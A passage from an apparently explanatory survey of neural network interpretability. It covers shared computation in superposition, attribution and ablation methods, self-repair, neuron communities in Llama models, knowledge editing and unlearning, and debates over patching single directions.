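where the matrix M describes the leakage. The neurons could lower the loss by fitting the second term, which is linear and so doesn't require computing any more ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the simple strategy disappeared. It also disappeared when they trained a network with M and then continued without it, so the leakage wasn't just helping training to find a good solution.

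Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then found a version that does seem to share its neurons. (Heimersheim worked on both papers.) They removed the leakage and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The network still handled only half the inputs when trained on the squared error, but with the fourth power it handled all 100 about equally well, with a loss about 28 times lower than that of the simple strategy.

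Whether it is better to ignore one input or share can depend on the exponent applied to the errors. For example, suppose ignoring one input gives an error of 1 on that input and 0 on the other, while sharing gives an error of 0.75 on both. The squares add up to 1 for ignoring and 1.125 for sharing, so ignoring one input is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, so sharing is better.

Each input in the new network used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. To check that these sets of neurons identified the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one input produced and moved them to another input's neurons. In every case they tried, the strongest output was then the one for the second input.

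In this network every input had its own coordinate, so the inputs shared neurons, but each incoming weight served only one input. A variant with the inputs along random directions learned the same solution, and we should expect its individual weights to serve several inputs.

So training can produce shared computation, but whether it does depends on details such as how the loss treats large errors. Language models train on another loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct next token, and neither experiment shows whether that loss tends to produce shared computation.

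### Reuse and duplication

A weight can serve several computations without being part of a reusable component. If a network has to add numbers in two places, it could use one adder for both or learn two separate ones. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested which happens. They froze a trained network's weights and used examples of a single task to learn a mask that keeps or removes each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights. The weights the mask keeps are the ones the network needs for that task.

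In their main test of reuse, a network computed two sums, a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each. These are the accuracies for an ordinary feedforward network:

| Weights kept | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for the first sum | 20% | 94% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. The network could still do the second sum almost perfectly without the weights it used for the first, so it had mostly learned addition twice. In a recurrent network, the weights for the two sums were even more clearly separated.

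In another experiment, a network had to either add or multiply, using the same inputs and outputs for both. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the first and last layers than in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the computations are similar. They suggest that a shared adder is hard to learn because the network would also have to route numbers to and from it, using the same weights for the routing and the arithmetic.

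Masks probably understate how much tasks share weights. The penalty removes any weight that contributes little to a task, so two masks could overlap little even if many weights had weak side effects on both tasks, like the entries of 1/4 in the first table.

However, *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) reports that follow-up work found larger language and vision models often do split tasks into modular subnetworks. It describes the overall evidence as mixed.

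Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers train the networks. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks to compute five arithmetic rules at once, then removed each weight in turn and measured the effect on every rule. They scored how strongly the effects of important weights were concentrated on a single rule. With no penalty on the weights, the median score in the last of the three hidden layers was 0.28. With a strong penalty on the weights' absolute size, which pushes many of them to zero, the median was 0.88, though the first layer's weights still served several rules. A penalty on the squares of the weights produced much less specialization. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, which is closer to the penalty on squares, so these results are no reason to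 expect training to separate the models' weights by task.

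## Attribution when neurons and weights are shared

"Which part of the network is responsible for this output?" can mean at least four things: where the relevant information is present, which parts are necessary for the output, which parts are sufficient for it, or how much each part contributed. If each part had one job that no other part did, the answers would usually agree. They can differ a lot when parts are shared between jobs or duplicate each other.

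### Four meanings of "responsible"

A part of a network contains information about a property if one could work out the property from that part's activations. Researchers usually test this by training a probe, a small classifier, to read the property from the activations. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, and Shi and colleagues place this kind of evidence near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature.

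The other three questions are causal. Let N be all the parts under study, and let m(S) be some measure of the output, such as the score of the correct answer, when only the parts in S keep their activations and the rest are at zero. For a set of parts C:

| Question | Quantity | Answer is yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Is C necessary? | m(N) − m(N without C) | it is large |
| Is C sufficient? | (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)) | it is close to 1 |
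| How much did part i contribute? | a share φ_i, where all the shares add up to m(N) − m(∅) | (a matter of degree) |

Arora and colleagues call the second quantity faithfulness, though they set the missing parts to their average activations instead of zero. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the removal. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart:

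Necessity = D_KL(p ‖ p without C)

Sufficiency = D_KL(p ‖ p with only C)

C is necessary if the first number is large and sufficient if the second is small. They also check that removing all the parts under study changes the prediction. Without this check, any set of neurons would pass the sufficiency test on a prompt where those parts make no difference.

Testing every neuron by removal is slow, because each neuron needs its own run of the model, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Gradient attribution estimates all of these effects from one forward pass and one backward pass. Shilov and colleagues define a neuron's score as

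|h · ∂log p/∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top choice for the next token. The derivative is the rate at which log p changes with h. If h is 2 and log p rises by 0.3 for each unit of h, the score is 0.6, which is the estimated change in log p from setting h to zero. This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it assumes the rate stays the same all the way down to zero. The absolute value also hides whether the neuron supports the prediction or opposes it.

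The estimate can still be good enough to find candidate neurons. Shilov and colleagues used it to rank the neurons of one layer on four kinds of arithmetic prompt. The top 40 included 61% to 93% of the neurons that earlier researchers had identified with a more elaborate method.

### One neuron, several features

The code that stores features A, B and C in two dimensions shows what sharing does to these measures. Treat its two coordinates as neurons. When only B is active, at strength 1, neuron 1 has an activation of −1/2 and neuron 2 has an activation of about 0.87. The table gives the readouts of A, B and C after the ReLU:

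| Active feature | Both neurons kept | Neuron 1 removed | Neuron 2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 3/4, 0) | (0, 1/4, 1/4) |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 3/4) | (0, 1/4, 1/4) |

When feature B is active, removing neuron 1 lowers B's readout from 1 to 3/4, and removing neuron 2 lowers it to 1/4. Neuron 2 therefore matters more to B than neuron 1 does, but it matters just as much to C as to B. Neuron 1 matters to all three features, so neither neuron belongs to a single feature.

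Removing neuron 2 also makes C appear at 1/4, although C was never in the input. Before the ReLU, neuron 1 adds 1/4 to C's readout and neuron 2 subtracts 3/4, so the ReLU receives −1/2 and outputs zero. Without neuron 2, nothing cancels the 1/4. But neuron 2 also supplies most of C's signal when C is active, so this result doesn't show that its function is to suppress C. A behaviour that appears after a removal may be a by-product of the removal.

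We can apply the gradient formula to each readout by substituting the readout for log p. For B, the formula gives 1/4 to neuron 1 and 3/4 to neuron 2, exactly matching the effects of removing them. For C, it gives zero to both neurons because ReLU is flat below zero, so it misses the false signal.

Measuring the information a neuron carries gives yet another answer. If we know that exactly one feature is active, at strength 1, we can identify it from neuron 2 alone, because that neuron's activation is 0 for A, 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Neuron 2 therefore carries full information about whether A is active, even though removing it has no effect on A's readout.

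In language models, researchers find more sharing between tasks when they examine large parts than when they examine single neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each task, the study used attribution scores to select a set of important parts, then compared the effect of removing that set with the effect of removing the other tasks' sets. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing the other tasks' sets, depending on the attribution method. When the parts were single neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points.

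Necessity is weak evidence that a part belongs to a particular task, because a whole MLP block may be necessary for almost everything the model does. Neurons were much more specific, but the ones selected varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for an example recurred in at least half of that task's examples.

### Several neurons, one job

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. Suppose two neurons feed an output that cannot go above 1:

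y = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

and both activations are 1. Removing either neuron leaves y at 1, so neither is necessary. Both gradients are zero as well, because h₁ + h₂ is 2 and a small change in either activation leaves y at its limit. But removing both neurons lowers y to 0. Anyone who tested neurons only one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Shilov and colleagues found a group of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that behaves much like this.

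Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way to divide the credit. Remove the parts one after another, note how much the output drops when part i goes, and average this drop over all possible orders:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_orders [m(S with i) − m(S)]

Here n is the number of parts and S is the set of parts that remain after i is removed. The two neurons in the example can be removed in two orders. If neuron 1 is removed first, the output doesn't change, and removing neuron 2 then lowers it by 1. In the other order, the effects are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each neuron 1/2, and the two shares add up to the whole output.

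Shapley values have a blind spot, which we can see by comparing this output with the conjunction neuron from earlier, again with both activations at 1:

| | min(1, h₁ + h₂) | ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when one neuron goes | 0 | 1 |
| Output when only one neuron stays | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient attribution of each neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each neuron | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first case either neuron is enough to produce the output, and in the second both are needed. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so an engineer can't use them to tell whether deleting one neuron would change the output. Removal effects and gradients do distinguish the cases, but they add up to 0 in the first and 2 in the second, while the output is 1 in both.

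Each measure is useful for something different:

- A probe is enough for monitoring, where one only wants to read a property from the activations.
- Necessity predicts what will happen if someone deletes a part.
- Sufficiency shows that a small set of parts can account for a behaviour, although other sets might do so too.
- Shapley values are suitable for sharing out credit when parts interact. They are expensive, because the number of subsets to test doubles with every added part. Six neurons have 64 subsets and 40 neurons have more than a trillion, so in practice one has to estimate the values from a sample of orders.
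- Gradient attribution is best for narrowing hundreds of thousands of neurons down to a few that one can test directly.

Integrated gradients, which Arora and colleagues also use, reduce the problem of flat regions by averaging the gradient over a range of activations, for instance from zero to the actual value. Whether this helps with redundancy depends on which activations vary. If h₁ goes from 0 to 1 while h₂ stays at 1, the output never changes and neuron 1 still gets an attribution of zero. If both rise together from 0 to 1, each has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the range and 0 for the second, so each gets 1/2.

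Such choices have a large effect in real models. Li and Subramani compared a method based on integrated gradients with RelP, which takes gradients through a copy of the network with linear approximations in place of its nonlinearities. Changing the method altered the set of heads and blocks found more than changing the task did. They measured overlap as the number of parts two sets share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two sets combined. The two methods' sets for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the first method's sets for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

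### Changing a shared weight

Attribution matters in practice when someone wants to correct a fact or remove a behaviour by changing the weights. A common approach treats an MLP's output weights W as a memory, as Park and Jo (2026) explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. The activations at the last token of a subject, such as "Lionel Messi", form a key k, and the memory returns a value v = Wk, which helps the model name his team. An edit adds a matrix Δ to W so that the same key gives a different value.

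If we want the value for k to change by d, the simplest choice is

Δ = d kᵀ / (k · k)

For any other key k′, the value then changes by

Δk′ = d (k · k′) / (k · k)

The edit leaves the output for a key at right angles to k unchanged, and changes the output for every other key in proportion to that key's overlap with k. This is another case of interference, and the edit makes it permanent.

Suppose the directions of A, B and C are the keys of three facts. Changing the value for B by d changes the values for A and C by −d/2 each. No choice of Δ can change B's value alone. The three directions add up to zero, so the changes to their values must also add up to zero. If B's value changes by d, the changes for A and C must add up to −d.

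The editing method AlphaEdit tries to protect other facts by allowing only edits that leave the values for their keys unchanged. In this small example, protecting A and C would leave no possible edit. A real MLP has far more room for edits because it has thousands of dimensions, but every additional fact with a new key direction reduces that room. *Moir* (2026) gives a similar reason for such protection, namely that the layers an editor changes do not store facts in isolation. *COMPKE* (2025), a benchmark for edited models, lists several studies in which edits disturbed unrelated facts or reasoning.

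### Finding a fact and editing it

One might expect edits to work best, and do least damage, at the place where the model stores the fact. Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a well-known way of looking for that place. The researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then runs it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings. In a third run the noise stays, but the activations at one place in the network go back to their values from the first run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restores:

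(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

For this prompt, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the first run and 0.001 in the second. If restoring a layer raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

Tracing tests sufficiency, meaning whether restoring one location is enough to bring back the answer. If two neurons are redundant, restoring either one would restore the whole output, so each would get the maximum score even though removing only one would not change the output.

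Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose which layers their editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, would change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact's tracing effect at a layer predicts how well editing that layer changes the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could state correctly. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

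Those percentages exaggerate the result a little. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But in tests of other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

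Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing a fact and editing it are different problems. Tracing shows where the activations carry the fact, while editing depends on where a change to the weights will alter the output. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Their study covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out a closer link between tracing and editing for other kinds of knowledge or for larger models.

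Later work supports the warning about tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with but did not exactly match the layers that tracing picked out, so they chose layers by trying edits directly. Tracing therefore seems more useful for finding a broad region than for choosing a layer.

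The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, is also unsafe. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that probes had identified as carrying information about truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and the same kind of edit to random heads did much less. This difference is weak evidence that truthfulness is located in the 16 heads, because it mostly reflects how well the simple edit suited the heads the probes had picked. When Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often worked just as well. For five of 24 heads they chose at random, editing that head alone was about as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

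The location of an edit can still matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers that add a fact to the activations. For a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained probes on each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. Edits there were harder to get around with multiple-choice questions, and harder to undo by retraining the model on half of the original facts, than edits at the locations found by causal tracing. The tracing-based edits were often no better than updating the whole model. Guo and colleagues suggest that tracing favours the parts that turn a fact into an answer. Changing those parts can leave the fact in the activations, so the model can still use it to answer a different kind of question.

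In all these studies, nobody knows where the facts really are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by putting facts into known weights. They continued training two language models on text that included the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, chosen for that group, while ordinary text could change any weight. They then tested several methods for making the smaller model forget some of these people's email addresses, and checked which weights the methods had changed.

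Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set changed in a more telling way than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, but it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a simple method that was given the location, which scored 0.915. But after the researchers fine-tuned the models on other personal details and prompted them repeatedly, the method given the location leaked the fewest email addresses, although SimNPO did equally well on phone and driver's licence numbers.

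Hase and colleagues found little benefit from localization even for erasing facts, partly because they judged an edit by the model's outputs, and many different changes to the weights can produce the right output. The location of the edit matters more if the aim is to make the old information hard to recover.

The planted weights were trained on ordinary text as well as the facts, yet the targeted method caused only a moderate loss of general ability. Sharing therefore doesn't make selective editing impossible. AlphaEdit did worse, and stronger settings damaged the facts to be forgotten and the facts to be kept almost equally. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that facts learned in ordinary training may not be confined to any small set of weights. They suggest that developers might do better to restrict where the model can store sensitive data during training than to search for it afterwards.

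## Ablation: switching parts off

When a researcher removes a neuron, later layers still need a number in place of its activation. The researcher has to choose that number, and the choice can change the result.

### What to put in its place

Zero ablation replaces a part's activation with zero. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on a randomly chosen input. Activation patching also uses the activation from another input, but the researcher picks one that differs from the original in a particular way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saving one part's activation, and inserting it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part probably matters for recalling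 where a landmark is.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 after plural subjects and 6 after singular ones, and half of all sentences are plural. Later layers subtract 8 and use the result as the score of "are" relative to "is". On a plural sentence, the score is 2. Here is what each replacement does to it:

| Replacement | New activation | Score of "are" over "is" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
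| Zero | 0 | −8 | 10 |
| Mean | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Random sentence | 10 or 6 | 2 or −2 | 0 or 4 |
| Singular version of the sentence | 6 | −2 | 4 |

Setting the neuron to zero has by far the largest effect, but only because no real sentence brings it anywhere near zero. Most of the drop comes from removing a constant that the later layers depend on. Setting the neuron to its mean of 8 removes only the information about number. But no real sentence puts the neuron at 8 either, so a later nonlinearity might respond strangely to that value.

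Resampling uses real activations, but the result depends on the sentence drawn. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and still found that the results varied a lot between them. Patching avoids this randomness, but it detects only what differs between the two inputs. A neuron that responds when the next word should be a city would have the same activation for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so patching it would have no effect.

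Zero can have side effects even when no later layer reads the part's output. Before scoring the next token, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, this divisor shrinks and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the resulting change in the correct token's score as

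Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · ΔD

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. D is the part's direct effect, meaning how much its own output adds to the score. Suppose the score is 15 and an attention head adds 0.5 of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half of what the head contributed. If the ratio is 1.05, the change is 0.75 − 0.525 = +0.225, so removing a helpful head *raises* the score.

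Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in the last layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head was supporting that token. They picked these heads to illustrate the effect, and zero ablation is not always so disruptive. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their comparison of tasks using mean ablation instead of zero ablation. The choice of ablation method may therefore matter less for broad comparisons than for measuring a single part.

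### Later layers can compensate

An ablation can also change what the rest of the network does. McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model in DeepMind's Chinchilla family and measured the direct effect of every other layer on the model's top answer, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer could add more to the answer's score. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

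Kevin Wang and colleagues had already seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2. They suspected that it was caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model also showed the effect, and its developers had trained it without dropout.

This self-repair is different from ordinary redundancy, although ablation may not distinguish them. Consider two neurons with

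h₁ = 1, h₂ = ReLU(1 − h₁), y = h₁ + h₂

Normally h₂ is 0 and neuron 1 supplies the whole output. If we set h₁ to zero, h₂ rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. Removing neuron 2 alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers the output to 0. These results are the same as for the redundant pair min(1, h₁ + h₂) in the previous section, so the Shapley values are again 1/2 each. But here neuron 2 does nothing until we remove neuron 1, and we have to look at the activations in the intact network to see that.

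Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair of individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as Δscore − ΔD, the part of the lost direct effect that is missing from the change in the final score. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the network overcompensated, so its prediction improved without the head. The change in the divisor accounted for possibly 30% of the self-repair. Some of the rest came from small sets of MLP neurons, which differed between prompts.

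One way to detect self-repair is to measure an ablation's effect twice, once with the activations of all later layers held at their original values and once with them recomputed after the ablation. Because self-repair varies between tokens, no fixed correction factor could turn the second measurement into the first.

### Neurons that matter together

Testing groups of neurons instead of single neurons would reveal redundancy, but Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of MLP neurons, before counting larger groups. Shilov and colleagues narrowed the search by looking for neurons that tend to matter on the same prompts. They ran the model on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they used gradient attribution at the final token to pick the five most influential neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

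They then built a graph that links two neurons if they were picked together much more often than expected. Raw counts would be misleading, since two unrelated neurons that are each picked on 1% of prompts would be picked together about 1,000 times in ten million prompts. A clustering algorithm divided the graph into groups, which they call communities. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts.

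They tested the groups on another ten million prompts. A group passes on a prompt if, within some set of its layers, removing it changes the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7, and removing all MLP neurons except the group and the always-on neurons changes it by at most 0.2. Removing everything except the always-on neurons must also change the prediction by at least 0.7. Each removal sets the neurons' activations to zero at the final token.

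One group makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". It has six neurons in six layers, all in the first half of the network. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top choice is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". These are the results for 8,000 prompts ending in "an":

| Neurons removed in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
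|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The third row is the most impressive, because all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers are at zero. Such an unusual state could easily have broken the prediction. It didn't, which is good evidence that the six neurons are sufficient in these layers. But the other 26 layers and all the attention blocks were still working, so this is far from a complete account of how the model handles "an".

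The removal result is harder to interpret. Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing them along with nearly everything else in their layers, so some of the damage must depend on what the remaining neurons do when the six are missing. As a control, removing six random neurons barely changed most predictions, but a random neuron may already be close to zero. A stricter control would remove neurons with activations about as large as those of the six.

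Shilov and colleagues also tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in the six layers removed except for the always-on ones:

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
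| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. The researchers call this redundant voting. The neurons contribute unequally, but several combinations of them are enough to produce the right outcome. Self-repair could also contribute, since the group's neurons in later layers might change their activity when an earlier one is removed. These tests do not distinguish self-repair from redundant voting.

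Some groups are less robust. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as Delta.exe, removing them changes the model's next word from "Delta" to "location". Removing only one of the seven, in layer 23, raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. In this test too, the other MLP neurons in the group's layers are already off, so removing the same neuron from the intact model might do less harm.

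### How much the groups cover

Shilov and colleagues found a group of neurons that passes the tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of the held-out prompts. A single group passes across at least four layers at once for 8.7% of the prompts, and across at least twelve for 3.3%. When groups are limited to 16 neurons, one passes in at least one layer for 6.7% of the prompts.

Some of this would happen by chance. In a smaller experiment, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, and the shuffled groups passed on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. A shuffled group might pass because it happens to contain a neuron that dominates one layer on that prompt. When they ranked neurons by activation size instead of attribution, the pass rate was only 2.5% to 2.7%, no better than shuffling. So the most active neurons are not necessarily the ones that determine the prediction.

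The researchers had a language model classify the groups, so the categories are approximate. Of the groups, 42% were for common phrases such as "each other", and another 20% were for suppressing a particular word. For example, one pair of neurons in layer 29 keeps the model from predicting "fraction" too often. Only 4% of groups were for retrieval and computation, including an eight-neuron group for addition. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models benefit from dedicating neurons to frequent computations that need precise answers. They also point out that their method finds frequent behaviours more easily.

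The method can miss groups for other reasons too. It looks only at the final token, so in "2+5=" it would miss neurons that process the 2 or the 5 earlier. At each setting, the clustering algorithm also puts every neuron in exactly one group. If a neuron takes part in two mechanisms, the algorithm must separate it from its partners in one of them or merge the two. Combining the six settings allows some overlap, but the number of groups a neuron belongs to is not a count of its jobs. The 10.3% is therefore not an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour small groups could explain.

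Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full "an" group passed, 99.7% ended in the article "an", so the group is very specific. This doesn't show that its individual neurons are, because each could still do something else on other prompts, alone or with different neurons.

### Whether a task uses the same parts each time

Shilov and colleagues started with neurons that recur together and then asked what they do, whereas Li and Subramani started with tasks that people had named, such as addition. They asked whether the same parts are important from one example to the next. For each of 1,000 examples, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples, then calculated what share of a typical example's selection it covers.

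For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the median share was 89% with one attribution method and 78% with the other. For single neurons, it was only about 4% with either method, although neurons were much more specific to a task than heads and blocks.

Neurons may be less erratic than the 4% suggests. A tenth of the neurons in these models is 23,000 to 35,000, and many of those probably matter little, so their ranking could easily change between examples. Roughly one to three thousand neurons per task still recurred. Removing them usually hurt performance more than removing a random set of the same size. The exceptions were a task about names, where removing them left accuracy unchanged, and Boolean logic, where the difference was small. There, the difference was also small for heads and blocks, even though these kept recurring, so a part can recur without being important.

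The overlap between tasks comes largely from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani also removed only the heads and blocks that one task used and another did not, but this generally hurt other tasks about as much as the task that used them. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

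Neurons recur in one study and hardly at all in the other, possibly because "addition" is a much broader category than "the word after *an*". According to Shilov and colleagues, earlier work found arithmetic neurons that detect whether a number falls in a certain range. If so, two sums with different numbers would use different neurons, and a circuit for addition as a whole would miss many of them. A model may therefore reuse small groups of neurons consistently without those groups matching the tasks that people name.

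### Patching a single direction

If features are directions, a researcher may want to replace only one direction of the activations and leave the rest alone. To patch from input A into input B along a direction v of length 1, one changes B's activation vector to

a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction that, when patched, changes the output as desired. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching such a direction can produce the right output even when the network doesn't normally use that direction.

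Their smallest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and unit 3 carries it. Unit 1 also varies with x, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 could change the output, but it is always zero. Suppose x is 1 and we patch in activations from a run where x was 5:

| Direction patched | h after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
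| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone doesn't work, but patching along v, the direction between them, works as well as patching unit 3. The difference in unit 1 makes the patch move the activations along v, which switches on unit 2. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores x in units 1 and 2.

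Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Mary". They tried to make the model answer "John" by patching, and measured how much each patch reduced its preference for "Mary". Patching all the neurons of one MLP layer increased the preference by 8%. Patching one trained direction in the same layer reduced it by 47%, but the reduction fell to 13.5% when they left out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer have no effect on its output, so it can contain many directions like unit 1. But a trained direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test.

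This could also explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed in layers that don't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple weight edit, so an edit may also work by opening a pathway that the model does not normally use.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They consider these directions facts about how a network represents information. They also argue that unit 3 would fail the test of leaving out the ignored part, even though everyone agrees it carries x. Without that part, unit 3's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

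That calculation uses a vector with length less than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so unit 3 passes. But the direction between units 1 and 2 then passes too, because leaving out its ignored part and rescaling gives the same vector. This network has only one output, so it is too simple to show whether the test works.

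The objections to the experiments are more persuasive. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. But the effect isn't negligible. The model's odds in favour of the right name average about 33 to 1, and a 47% reduction in the score difference would lower them to about 6 to 1. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction would probably not work for any other fact.

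*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests comparing any trained direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. For small changes, the effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of the whole, so one direction can exceed the whole only if the others push the output the opposite way. If the effects added up exactly in GPT-2's MLP layer, the other directions would have a combined effect of about −8 − 47 = −55%. Makelov and colleagues describe the illusion similarly, as two sets of directions whose effects normally cancel.

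On this description, both sides have a point. The direction has a causal effect, which matters to someone who wants to steer or edit the model. But if other directions normally cancel that effect, it is misleading to attribute the model's ordinary output to it.

The training objective can also exaggerate a direction's effect, because DAS usually rewards larger changes in the output without limit. In one example with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a direction just before the output that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state did. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared, and they found the same across fourteen models.

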